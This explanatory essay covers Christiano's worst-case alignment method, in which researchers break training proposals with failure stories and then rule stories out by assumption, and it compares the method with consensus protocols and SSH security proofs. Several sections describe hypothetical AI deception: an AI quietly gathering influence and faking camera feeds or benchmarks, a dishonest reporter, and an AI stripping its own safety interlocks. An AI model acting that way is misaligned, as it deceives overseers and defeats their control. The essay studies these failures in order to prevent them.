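# Ruling out AI failure stories by assumption: the method and the example of strategy-stealing

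## How researchers test alignment proposals with failure stories

AI alignment researchers try to get AI systems to do what people want. Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known theorists, uses "alignment" in a narrow sense that he calls intent alignment. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he said that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its users want, and misaligned if it is trying to do something else. An aligned system can still make mistakes, as a well-meaning assistant can. According to the OpenAI Foundation, which appointed him to its board in 2026, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit.

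Christiano's concern is largely about scale. One bad employee can do only limited damage, but he asked Filan to picture ten for every living person, doing virtually all of the important intellectual work. He argued that people could not easily take that work back, because they would have no comparably efficient way to get things done and the machines would by then be able to stop them.

For the same reason, a safe method that nobody can afford to use is of little help. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) point out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that if a dangerous design works very well, someone will have a strong incentive to build it. A good proposal therefore has to be competitive, meaning that the aligned system costs little more and performs little worse than the unaligned one it replaces. Theory alone may not settle whether a proposal is competitive. Christiano notes that a theoretical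 argument might show that the extra cost has some limit, but not whether the aligned system costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much.

Christiano uses the term egregious misalignment for cases where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it, as opposed to milder problems such as padding its answers. In March 2021 he described how he searches for a training method that avoids egregious misalignment.

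### Proposing an algorithm, then breaking it

The researcher thinks of a plausible training algorithm and then tries to tell a failure story about it, meaning a concrete, plausible sequence of events in which the algorithm leads to egregious misalignment or cannot compete. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm, even if the events are unlikely. The researcher then repairs the algorithm or invents another, and repeats the process. Christiano and colleagues present this process as a game between a "builder" who proposes algorithms and a "breaker" who looks for counterexamples.

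Researchers do this on paper, usually before anyone writes code. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a guide based mostly on conversations with Christiano, recommends moving quickly between the steps. Its author would start to worry after about three days on any one step, because the researcher learns most from the interplay between them.

Christiano's first example starts with an algorithm that a developer might well try. It has three parts:

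1. The AI sees the world through cameras and acts by sending commands to motors. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any given series of actions.
2. People watch the predicted videos and rate how good each future looks. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings.
3. When the AI is in use, it searches for a plan whose predicted video would get a high rating.

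In the failure story, the prediction model becomes more accurate about the world than the people who rate its videos. Some of the plans open to the AI gain influence in ways that the prediction model represents clearly but people cannot see or follow. With enough influence, the AI can tamper with the cameras so that they show a convincing fiction, which can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about. The search therefore settles on a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to fake what the cameras show.

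The search in this story ranks plans by how the video looks, so the plan with the faked video ranks highest, even though nobody set out to build a deceptive machine. Christiano thought this kind of failure was fairly likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and that it might take a long time. The odds hardly mattered for his purposes. He could find nothing he knew about the world that contradicted the story, so he concluded that human feedback of this kind could not handle the worst plausible case.

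A story this abstract could still contain a hidden mistake, so the researcher next fills in the details. For example, the developers might want the AI to design a new computing cluster, and the AI might corrupt the benchmarks they use to measure the cluster's performance. It might do this by changing configuration files, which opens a security hole that nobody understands, and by sending an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Each added detail gives the researcher a chance to notice that the story makes no sense, or that it depends on something odd about the world.

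### Two attempts to repair the algorithm

Iterated amplification tries to fix the problem by giving the human raters AI assistants, which can, for example, point out consequences of a plan that the raters missed. In Christiano's failure story, the AI learns its model of the world through an enormous search over possible models, and nobody can split this search into pieces small enough for the assistants to check. The resulting model predicts events that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. The raters must either give up these valuable predictions and become uncompetitive, or trust a model they cannot inspect, which again leaves them open to the faked video.

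Imitative generalization restricts the search to models of the world that people can understand, with help from assistants if necessary. Training looks for a model that seems plausible to people and lets them predict a camera's video, in the hope that they can then tell whether someone has hacked the camera. In the failure story, the best model describes the world atom by atom and predicts the video without mentioning cameras, people or hacking. Adding those higher-level facts would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so training leaves them out.

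Christiano found a flaw in this last story. A computer cannot simulate the world atom by atom if it is part of that world. But the AI could still use a model that is somewhat more detailed than human concepts, or just alien to them, which would cause the same difficulty. He kept the amended story and went back to looking for a better algorithm.

Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it is not. In the discussion of his method, one reader objected that one can always tell a version of the same story, in which developers cannot fully control how an AI thinks, so it does something terrible in some new situation. Christiano agreed that he could start there, but he would then ask what the model learned, why it behaved well in training, and why the new situation leads it to cause harm. He keeps adding detail until the story becomes implausible or he is fairly convinced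 that the remaining gaps could be filled. He accepts that deciding when to stop takes judgment. This makes the method hard for others to copy, since two careful researchers could disagree about whether a given story counts.

### Why plan for the worst case

Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts nobody yet knows, such as what large neural networks learn and how they behave in situations unlike their training. Christiano wanted a method that works however those facts turn out. This aim, worst-case alignment, is to find a competitive method for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. It is a much higher standard than working in practice, and he conceded that it might be impossible to meet.

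He nevertheless expected it to make the research easier in some ways. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often quicker than working out how it would usually behave. A method that survives a wide range of imagined failures also has a good chance of working on future AI, even if researchers don't know what that AI will look like or when it will arrive. Because the method has to work everywhere, researchers can test it on toy cases simple enough to reason through completely.

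In a toy case from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that operates a high-security vault containing a diamond. The owner watches through a camera, and the AI could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the picture. Adding more cameras might help for a while, but a sufficiently sophisticated system might fool those too, so they do not want to rely on this. They would rather get the facts from the model that predicts what the camera will show, since it must somehow represent the tampering to predict the picture.

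The builder proposes a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. The breaker then supposes that the prediction model and the human raters both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, and that the two nets differ. Training might produce a reporter that translates the model's variables into human terms and answers honestly, or one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give identical answers throughout training, but once the tampering is too good for people to spot, the second will say that the diamond is safe. Nothing in the training data favors the honest reporter, so the builder has to try again.

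The authors acknowledge that real AI systems are much messier than this. But they argue that reasoning of this kind is neither inconsistent nor physically impossible, so a training strategy "is not allowed to fail" when it occurs. Christiano adds that he has seen no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated, and he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that this approach may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

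Researchers also disagree on a more basic question, whether the standard is attainable. Christiano has a strong intuition that egregious misalignment is a strange kind of failure that competent designers should be able to avoid, whatever the facts about neural networks. Some readers found this bizarre, because they expect deception and resistance by default from a system that pursues almost any goal hard enough. Christiano replied that software is insecure by default too, yet he still regards a break-in as the result of an avoidable design mistake. The comparison gives his optimism some support, but less than it first appears to, because programmers know a good deal about how to write secure code, while nobody in 2021 could sketch a powerful AI that would reliably avoid egregious misalignment.

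In 2021, Christiano estimated a 25 to 50% chance of finding a method for which he and others could not think of a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He based this largely on intuition and on the record of theoretical computer science and mathematics, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they cannot. He also saw about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel.

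### What has changed since 2021

No proposal has yet passed the test as a complete solution. When ARC offered prizes for ideas about the diamond problem, *Prizes for ELK proposals* stated that ARC's researchers could describe a failure for every training strategy they had thought of.

ARC has since changed its research more than the standard it uses to judge the results. Its website still says that its researchers are dissatisfied with an algorithm if they can tell any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down. Its main project is now to explain a neural network's behavior mechanistically, using the network's internal computation instead of samples of its outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC staff member, describes the hope of using such explanations to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then training the model to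 lower that estimate. It still uses hacked cameras as an example of what could go wrong. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about one part of this work, ARC's Jacob Hilton says that ARC is interested in worst-case behavior because a failure that is extremely rare in testing can become much more common when conditions change.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its project as a backup plan in case existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of that at 20 to 30%. He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. His 2021 estimate was about a different question, so comparing the two does not show whether his confidence has fallen. He now thinks that the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, which he says he underrated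 in 2016. In the discussion below the post, someone replying on ARC's behalf says that its researchers would still check an algorithm against a model that is scheming to take over.

### When every algorithm looks doomed

Christiano expected to get stuck. The best outcome of the loop would be a precise algorithm with no known failure story, ready for someone to build and test, but he thought it more likely that all of his current algorithms would look doomed in the worst case. He listed several things to do then:

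- **Invent a new algorithm.** The stories about how earlier proposals failed show which difficulties it has to handle.
- **Examine the failure stories again.** More detail may reveal that a story contradicts itself, as the atom-by-atom simulation did.
- **Look for a general obstacle.** If many algorithms fail in similar ways, the researcher can try to combine their stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible. Christiano counts this as a kind of success, since it could reveal what makes the problem hard.
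- **Add an assumption about the world.** If the stories conflict with something the researcher believes about the world, he can state that belief openly and throw out the stories that violate it. Christiano's example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which says roughly that people can match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence.

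## What it means to discard a story by assumption

Adding an assumption changes what the researcher is trying to show. In the discussion below *My research methodology*, the 2021 post in which Christiano described his approach, one commenter wrote out the original goal in logical form: there exists an alignment proposal such that, for every plausible world, the proposal is safe in that world. Let x stand for a proposal, y for a plausible world, and P(x, y) for the claim that x is safe and competitive in y. The goal is then

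∃x ∀y P(x, y)

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A failure story describes a world y in which P(x, y) is false, so one story is enough to reject x.

Now suppose the researcher adds an assumption A, and A(y) means that the assumption is true in world y. The goal becomes

∃x ∀y (A(y) → P(x, y))

where the arrow means "if … then". In a world where A is false, this formula demands nothing of x. The researcher can ignore that world, however badly x behaves in it.

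A proposal that meets the new goal comes with a guarantee that x is safe if A holds. Excluding the worlds where A fails does not make them less likely, and if the developers turn out to live in one of them, they have no guarantee.

Every proposal that meets the first goal also meets the second, but not vice versa. The second goal is easier, and how much easier depends on A. If A were false in every plausible world, every proposal would meet the second goal, even one that did nothing to prevent deception. So we learn little from a proposal meeting the second goal until we know which worlds the researcher has excluded.

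Christiano wants researchers to say concretely what they are assuming, and why the unrealistic nature of a story excuses egregious misalignment.

### Four ways to drop a failure story

A researcher might drop a story for any of four reasons, and they have quite different consequences.

| Reason for dropping the story | Could the events still happen? | What becomes of the rejected algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
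| The story contradicts itself | No | It is back in play |
| The story contradicts known facts | Only if the supposed facts are wrong | It is back in play |
| A better algorithm handles the story | Yes, but they no longer end in disaster | The better algorithm replaces it |
| An assumption excludes the story | Yes, and they would still end in disaster | It is back in play, on condition that the assumption holds |

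Known facts about training can rule out a story without any new assumption. In most stories, training produces a particular harmful model. Christiano sometimes tries to show that a different model would do better on the training data, or that training would find it more easily. If he succeeds, training would have produced that model instead, so the story fails.

### The low-level physics story

Finding a contradiction in a story may bring a researcher only temporary relief, as Christiano found with the atom-by-atom story about imitative generalization.

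In the first version, a computer stores the video as bits, and the AI's simulation of the world includes that computer. So the AI only needs a procedure for reading the bits off the simulated computer, and doesn't have to learn how the atoms relate to cameras or people.

Training favors models that predict the data well and have a high prior probability (their probability before anyone looks at the data). Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability, and that an account of cameras and people takes 50 extra bits. Adding the account makes the model's prior probability about a quadrillion times lower. It does not improve the predictions, because the atoms already determine every pixel. Training therefore selects the shorter model.

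When Christiano noticed that the computer would have to simulate itself, he allowed himself "a temporary sigh of relief".

But the calculation above applies equally to his repaired version, in which the AI's concepts are merely alien or more detailed than ours. The calculation requires only that the model predict the video without human concepts and that adding those concepts make the description longer.

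A researcher could discard the repaired story by assuming that people can always learn whatever concepts are best for prediction. Imitative generalization would then be a viable option again. But an AI with alien concepts would be just as possible as before, and the algorithm would still fail if training produced one.

One commenter wondered why people wouldn't notice that they couldn't predict the high-level things they care about, and send the AI back to find another model. This changes the algorithm, since training would now reject models that don't let people predict those things. It might help, but a model could still pass the way the dishonest reporter does in the diamond example, by being right wherever people can check and wrong elsewhere.

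### Counterexample-guided methods in programming

Computer scientists already have procedures for finding an x that works for every y. The commenter who wrote out Christiano's goal compared his method to this family of counterexample-guided techniques, which replace one hard question with two easier searches:

1. Choose any x, and start an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Search for a y on which x fails. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, add that y to the list.
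3. Search for an x that works for every y on the list, and return to step 2.

The list is short, so the search in step 3 has only a few cases to satisfy.

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis uses this loop to write programs. Suppose the task is to find a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. The first candidate is "return a". It fails on the pair (1, 2), so that pair goes on the list. The next candidate, "return b", handles (1, 2) but fails on (2, 1). The third candidate, "return a if a is larger, otherwise return b", handles both pairs. A search for further counterexamples finds none, so the loop stops. In Christiano's version, the candidates are training algorithms and the list contains failure stories.

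Suppose instead that the programmer gets stuck after the second candidate and assumes that a is never larger than b. The pair (2, 1) violates this assumption, so the programmer deletes it from the list, and "return b" becomes a correct answer. The program still gives the wrong result on (2, 1), and the programmer is only assuming that nobody will enter that pair.

The commenter's other example, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, is closer to what happened with the physics story. Engineers use it to check whether an existing program can go wrong. They check a simplified description of the program, because the program itself has too many possible states to examine. For example, a program might start with the number 4, repeatedly add 2, and at each step divide by the current number minus 5. If the description records only that the number is positive, the checker warns that the program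 might divide by zero, because the number could be 5. This is a false alarm, since the real program only reaches 4, 6, 8 and so on. The engineers remove it by also recording that the number is even.

Adding an assumption discards a genuine counterexample, and so changes the problem. Synthesis instead responds to a genuine counterexample by changing the program, and abstraction refinement removes only events that could never occur. Programmers often limit the inputs a program must handle, but they normally write the limit into the specification before the search begins, whereas Christiano adds his assumption after getting stuck. He first asks whether the stories contradict anything he knows about the world, but a researcher in this position will be tempted to choose whichever assumption removes the stories they could not beat.

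Christiano's loop also has no clear stopping point. For some problems, a computer can establish that no counterexample exists, but a researcher looking for failure stories can only run out of ideas. Another commenter noticed that Christiano was looking for an algorithm for which nobody can think of a plausible failure story, which is a weaker standard than there being none. Christiano replied that the difference would not matter until somebody had an algorithm that met the weaker standard, which he thought was a long way off. He would then look for an argument that no failure story is possible. Any assumptions he had added along the way would become premises of that argument.

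### Assumptions about the environment and about the AI

In the formula, A can be an assumption about anything. An environment assumption is an explicit claim about the world an AI operates in, such as who controls its resources or which institutions are watching it. The strategy-stealing assumption is largely an environment assumption, because it concerns what groups of people can do in competition with an unaligned AI.

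Researchers can also make assumptions about what neural networks learn. One commenter described an AI with safety interlocks, which are design features that make it easier for people to keep control. The AI uses a learned model to predict the results of its actions, some of which would modify its own computer and remove the interlocks. If the model wrongly predicted that such an action would leave the computer untouched and produce more paperclips than any other plan, the AI might take it. The commenter assumed that the risk of this error is very low, and suggested using simulations and real-life experiments to support the assumption.

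The commenter asked Christiano whether such an assumption would fit his method. It excludes the worlds in which the model makes the error, so logically it works like any other assumption. But Christiano wanted an algorithm that is safe whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be, and this assumption makes the AI's safety depend on one of those facts.

Christiano did not expect to avoid this dependence entirely, because he thought most alignment schemes would rest on some quantities that only experiments can measure. For example, researchers might need to show that models can learn certain aspects of human preferences easily enough. He regarded this as unusually easy to check, because if the models of 2021 could do a task, later ones probably could too. It is much harder to run an experiment on how institutions and rival groups will behave once powerful AI is everywhere.

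Some stories can be excluded only by an assumption about which models are possible. A commenter named Ofer gave one that applies to every competitive scheme that relies on helper models. In this story, no model is both useful enough to help people build or evaluate safe AI and simple enough for researchers to trust or check without another helper. The developers eventually train a helper that is egregiously misaligned, with nothing available to catch it. Ofer compared this to evolution. The first mammal was simple but not useful, humans might be useful but are not simple, and no creature in between seems to have been both. Discarding this story requires assuming that a suitable helper exists, which better institutions cannot make true.

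### Lowering the goal

A researcher can also keep every plausible world and ask for less in each, which changes P but not A. In the story about iterated amplification, for example, the researcher could give up on competitiveness and have the developers refuse any model they cannot inspect. If the researcher then argues that nobody else will build the dangerous version, they are making an environment assumption, which they must defend separately.

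Christiano is willing to rule out a story if the AI in it is too weak, because he sees no need to align models that cannot speak natural language or roughly understand what people want. He has decided that his method need not cover such models, without claiming that they don't exist.

Researchers may also set worlds aside because those worlds are probably safe. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* recommends concentrating on cases in which people cannot find and fix an AI's problems by trial and error, since people probably survive in the other cases. If that is right, ignoring the easier worlds does little harm. By contrast, an assumption such as strategy-stealing removes worlds in which the algorithm fails, so the result could be disastrous if the assumption is false.

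### Two borderline assumptions

Assuming that the AI is aligned rules out every story about egregious misalignment, whatever training method the developers use. The resulting guarantee is "if the AI is aligned, it is not egregiously misaligned", which is true of any algorithm and so gives no reason to choose one over another.

One way to catch such cases is to ask whether changing the training algorithm could make the assumption true or false. Whether the AI is aligned depends on which algorithm the developer chooses, while a powerful regulator could exist regardless.

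"Humans notice deception" is harder to classify, because it sounds like a fact about people. Another commenter's retelling of the human-feedback story shows the difficulty. Some dim goblins build an AI as smart as an average human and reward it for how much assembled furniture they see on video. The goblins lose track of objects that are out of sight for a couple of minutes. The AI learns to switch off its cameras and drag in furniture from the office next door, and it gets a high rating from the goblins, who conclude that it can create furniture by magic.

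Whether overseers notice deception depends on the AI's capability as well as on the overseers, and the training algorithm affects that capability. A researcher can clarify the assumption that overseers will notice deception by splitting it into a claim about the environment, such as "independent inspectors have full access to the system's records," and a claim about the AI, such as "no model that this training produces can fool those inspectors." The first could easily be true while the second is false.

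### Disagreement over what is plausible

All of this depends on a set of plausible worlds that nobody has defined. Christiano acknowledged that his problem statement is very imprecise about what makes a story plausible, and about which assumptions an algorithm may rely on. One reader tried to locate his method on a scale of five standards that an alignment scheme might have to meet:

1. **Naive:** someone can tell a story about how the scheme works.
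2. **Typical-case:** after a hard search for failures, failure still does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. **Worst-case:** after a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure.
4. **Ordinary paranoia:** nobody can think of a failure that is even logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset:** there is also an explicit argument that the scheme will not fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

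The reader pointed out that the worst-case standard gets closer to the typical-case one if the researcher is strict about what counts as plausible, and closer to ordinary paranoia if the researcher is lenient. Christiano agreed that there is a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line. He was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less plausible over time, until it was obviously not going to happen.

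When the line between plausible and implausible stories is vague, it is easy to add assumptions without admitting it. Suppose a researcher finds it absurd that an outside attacker would help an AI tamper with its cameras, and drops the story as implausible. The final result still reads "safe in every plausible world", with no condition attached. Writing down "no outside attacker will help the AI" would let other people see the condition and dispute it.

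The objection that one can always tell a version of the same failure story is a more serious difficulty. It came from Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who created the Alignment Newsletter. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he spelled the story out in four steps:

1. Developers use the algorithm to train a model for some task.
2. They fail to consider a circumstance that might arise, even with AI assistance.
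3. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in all the circumstances they did consider, but fails in this one.
4. The circumstance arises, and the model does something unsafe.

Shah argued that overseers with AI assistants are still limited, so there will always be circumstances in which nobody has tested the constraints they place on an AI's thinking. He thought it was practically impossible to prove that the constraints would never misfire. He compared the problem to human thinking, which people had to adapt when COVID-19 arrived and which would be useless in a universe with different physics. He did not claim that the story was probable, and admitted that he could not usually fill in the specifics, since an assisted overseer could think of anything he could. But he thought the story passed Christiano's test, because some way of completing it is consistent with everything we know.

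If Shah's outline counts as a failure story, no algorithm can meet the original goal. An assumption would not help much either, because excluding a story this general comes close to assuming the algorithm is safe. The researcher would have to assume that the developers considered every circumstance that matters, or that the model never misfires dangerously.

Christiano reasonably asks why the new circumstance leads the AI to cause harm, since a model in an unfamiliar situation might just do its job badly. The researcher can also use the answer to decide what to assume. For instance, if the disaster depends on an outside attacker, the researcher can consider whether it is reasonable to assume there are no such attackers.

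Christiano has to judge how much detail is enough. The bare claim that an algorithm fails and everyone dies is plausible but uninformative. A complete story would specify every parameter of the model, and there might be a billion of them. He aims for something in between, and asks for more detail only a limited number of times before he accepts that a story is plausible enough.

Christiano compared his position with that of theorists who study ordinary algorithms. They might ask how an algorithm performs on a graph made of two dense clusters joined by only two edges, and they could list every point and edge if they had to. Nobody can describe a whole world that completely, and he conceded that the theorists have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. He thought the difference was usually one of degree, since theorists rarely need to write out the full graph. Shah did not think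 he and Christiano disagreed, but he doubted he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions well enough to use the method himself.

The history of iterated amplification suggests how much these judgments can shift. Shah recalled that around 2016 people had objected that the method would struggle to translate between two languages using helpers who know only one of them. He saw Christiano's later failure story as mostly a clearer and more general version of that objection, and asked what had changed. Christiano answered that he could probably always have told some story about how amplification might fail, but until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided that it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He said he had held the earlier view partly because he had not yet worked out what an algorithm had to do to be safe in the worst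 case.

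## How computer science uses assumptions to escape the worst case

Computer scientists sometimes prove that a problem has no solution in the worst case, then solve it by assuming something about the world. They state these assumptions precisely, so they can work out what each one makes possible and what happens if it is false.

Two areas of computer science have come up in the debate over Christiano's method: distributed computing, which studies computers that work together over a network, and cryptography. A commenter compared the method to advice from Nancy Lynch, a leading researcher in distributed computing, who said that she and her colleagues switched between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it whenever they got stuck. Christiano himself brought up cryptography.

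### Why computers cannot always agree

Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank's records and must agree whether to record or discard a transfer. Some might crash, but all those that reach a decision must reach the same one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one computer might crash and nothing limits how long messages take.

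The problem is simplified in other respects. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and the computers never send false information. But the computers have no synchronized clocks, and they cannot detect whether a silent computer has crashed or is just slow. They may wait forever for it to respond, but if they go ahead without it, it may come back and decide differently.

Fischer and colleagues call a state of the system bivalent if it could still lead to either decision. They prove that the system can start in a bivalent state and remain bivalent forever.

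An example with three computers shows why a bivalent starting state exists. Each computer begins with a vote of 0 (discard) or 1 (record). The protocol discards the transfer if all three vote 0 and records it if all three vote 1. Suppose each of the starting votes 000, 001, 011 and 111 allows only one outcome. The outcome must then switch somewhere along this list, say between 001 and 011, which differ only in the second computer's vote. But if that computer crashes before sending anything, the other two have the same information in both cases and must make the same decision, which contradicts the switch. So at least one of these starting states could lead to either outcome.

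Now take any bivalent state in which a message is waiting for some computer, p. The network can always deliver that message, perhaps after some other events, and leave the system bivalent. If it could not, there would be a point where delivering the message immediately settles the decision one way, and delivering it just after one other event settles it the other way. There are two cases:

- **The other event happens at a different computer.** The order of the two events then makes no difference to the resulting state, so they cannot settle the decision in opposite ways.
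- **Both events happen at p.** Suppose p goes silent just before them. The remaining computers must decide without it, since it may have crashed. But p could then wake up and process the events in a way that leads to the opposite decision.

Both cases end in a contradiction. The network can therefore repeat the process forever, giving each computer its turn and delivering the oldest message waiting for it. Every message arrives and no computer crashes, yet no computer ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause this, because it prevents the protocol from relying on any one computer to reply.

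To make agreement possible in practice, Fischer and colleagues suggested more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. In the notation of the previous section, a timing assumption adds a condition A, and a weaker requirement changes P.

They also gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the computers are working at the start and none crashes later. This assumption excludes the case where p stops responding partway through, but few operators could promise that no machine will crash while the protocol is running.

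### Assuming that the network eventually settles down

Computers can reach agreement if message delays and differences in computer speed have known, fixed limits, because the computers can be programmed with how long to wait. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) examines whether weaker assumptions are enough. In one of its models, the designer knows the limit on delays, but the limit applies only after some unknown moment. Before then, messages can arrive late or not at all.

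They describe this as a game against an adversary. The adversary picks the limit, the designer supplies a protocol, and the adversary then picks when the limit takes effect. The protocol must work whenever that is. The assumption excludes only networks in which the limit never takes effect, and in practice the limit has to hold only long enough for the computers to finish.

One of their protocols works for five computers of which up to two may crash. The computers take turns as leader, and each turn goes as follows:

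1. The leader asks the others which decisions they would accept.
2. If at least three computers, possibly including the leader, would accept a decision, the leader proposes it.
3. Computers that receive the proposal lock onto it and tell the leader.
4. The leader makes the decision final once three computers have locked onto it.

A later leader would also need three computers to accept a different decision, but only two would be free to do so. Computers can sometimes release a lock, but Dwork and colleagues prove that the locks behind a final decision stay in place. If messages are late, the leader receives messages from too few computers and the turn ends without a decision.

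So if the network never settles down, the computers may wait forever and the bank's customers may be left waiting for a transfer, but the computers will not end up with conflicting records.

Dwork and colleagues show that any protocol that solves the problem whenever the network eventually settles down must also prevent disagreement when the network never settles down. Suppose two computers disagreed on Tuesday. The network could still settle down on Wednesday, whatever it had done before. That would satisfy the assumption, so the protocol would have failed in a case it was supposed to handle.

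The guarantee still depends on how many computers are faulty. More than half must work properly if the faulty ones only crash, and more than two-thirds must work properly if the faulty ones may send false messages. If too many send false messages, the theorem no longer guarantees even agreement.

DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007) credited the work on this assumption with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems.

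### What a cryptographic proof assumes

Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that nobody could break a scheme, so they usually start by assuming that no feasible amount of computing can solve a certain mathematical problem. This is called a hardness assumption. For example, an RSA user publishes the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Factoring 3,233 into 53 and 61 is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to factor a number with hundreds of digits. The main evidence that no efficient way exists is that many people have tried to find one and failed.

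A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break a cryptographic scheme could also solve a problem assumed to be hard. The assumption therefore rules out every such attacker.

The proof also needs a security model, which defines what an attacker can see and do, and what counts as a break. In one common model, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one, and tries to guess which one was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than chance. Stronger models also let the attacker send encrypted data to the receiver and see how the receiver responds.

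Christiano thinks early cryptographers worked much as he does. They told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned those stories into precise definitions.

A security model also contains assumptions, though they are easier to miss than hardness assumptions. If the model gives an attacker no way to measure how long the receiver takes to respond, a theorem proved in that model covers only attackers who cannot measure response times. The researchers who proved it may never have thought of this as a condition.

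### The security proofs for SSH

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers and protecting other internet traffic. It divides data into packets, encrypts each one and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre published the first formal security analysis of this part of SSH in 2002.

*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) explains that the 2002 analysis found a weakness in standard SSH: an attacker with enough control over the network could tell which of two chosen messages SSH had encrypted. The analysis therefore did not prove standard SSH secure, but it did show that any of several small changes would make the protocol provably secure.

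In the 2002 model, the receiver takes in a complete packet and either accepts it or returns a single kind of error. A real SSH receiver cannot work this way, because each packet begins with an encrypted length field, which the model leaves out. The receiver must decrypt this field to know how much data to wait for before it can check the tag.

It also left out two facts about SSH in practice. OpenSSH, the software behind most SSH servers, reacted differently to different errors, and an attacker could send it data a little at a time. The receiver's visible behavior therefore depended on what it had just decrypted, so an attacker could learn part of a message by watching that behavior.

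Albrecht and colleagues calculated that an attacker would recover 32 bits from OpenSSH only about once in 262,000 tries, and each try ended the connection. But the attack also applied to one of the modified versions that the 2002 analysis had proved secure.

| Version of SSH | 2002 analysis | 2009 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SSH | Insecure in theory | Attack recovers parts of messages from OpenSSH |
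| SSH-$NPC, which starts each packet with a fresh random value | Provably secure | Vulnerable if programmers add it to OpenSSH in the obvious way |
| SSH-CTR, which encrypts with a running counter | Provably secure | Resists this attack, but needs a new proof |

The 2002 theorem was still correct about the system in the model. It did not apply to SSH-$NPC as programmers would naturally build it, because that system would have a length field.

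In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) repaired the model to reflect these features of SSH and OpenSSH. They then proved SSH-CTR secure under reasonable assumptions about the encryption and tagging algorithms. In their view, the 2009 attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis.

The repair took much longer to reach people's computers. OpenSSH changed its default settings to prefer counter-based encryption, but many operators kept running vulnerable versions. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues scanned the internet in late 2015 and found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still open to the 2009 attack (*A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*).

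Researchers have since found other weaknesses in SSH. In the Terrapin attack, an attacker deletes messages from a connection without the two computers noticing. According to the IETF's *Terrapin attack and strict KEX*, some newer encryption options were vulnerable, but the combination used in SSH-CTR was safe. The repaired proof covered only SSH-CTR, not the vulnerable options.

### Dai and Christiano on cryptography's record

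In a comment on Christiano's 2021 post, Wei Dai, a longtime participant in alignment discussions, asked why the comparison with cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made Dai. He also asked whether Christiano would want "alignment proofs" before letting an AI become potentially superintelligent, and what Christiano would do if nobody could be very confident in their definitions and assumptions.

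Christiano said he wasn't sure why it didn't. In his experience, theorists can usually describe hypothetical attacks that a security model leaves out, and practical systems remain vulnerable mostly because people don't prioritize security. He expected that even a layperson with a theoretical background, such as himself, could quickly find attacks that a typical proof doesn't rule out. But he said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

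He suggested testing this by comparing a published model of SSH with a modern implementation. He guessed that people already knew of an important weakness in the model. If not, he thought an interested layperson could probably find one with moderate effort.

The history of SSH partly supports him. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the 2002 analysis recognized that decryption could fail in several ways, even though its model reported every failure identically. The OpenSSH team had seen only a brief description of the new attack, but thought it was substantially similar to a weakness they already knew about.

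But the case also supports Dai's worry. The researchers knew in 2002 that real decryption was more complicated than their model, and they still proved a version secure that would have been vulnerable in practice. About six years passed before anyone announced the attack. Knowing that a model leaves something out is useful, but someone still has to work out whether the omission matters.

Another reason Christiano doubted the comparison is that cryptographers defend a system against attackers who already exist, whereas alignment researchers are mostly trying to avoid creating an attacker. If they succeed, some gaps in their reasoning may do no harm because no AI is looking for them, but if they fail, the AI may be better at finding gaps than the people who checked the argument.

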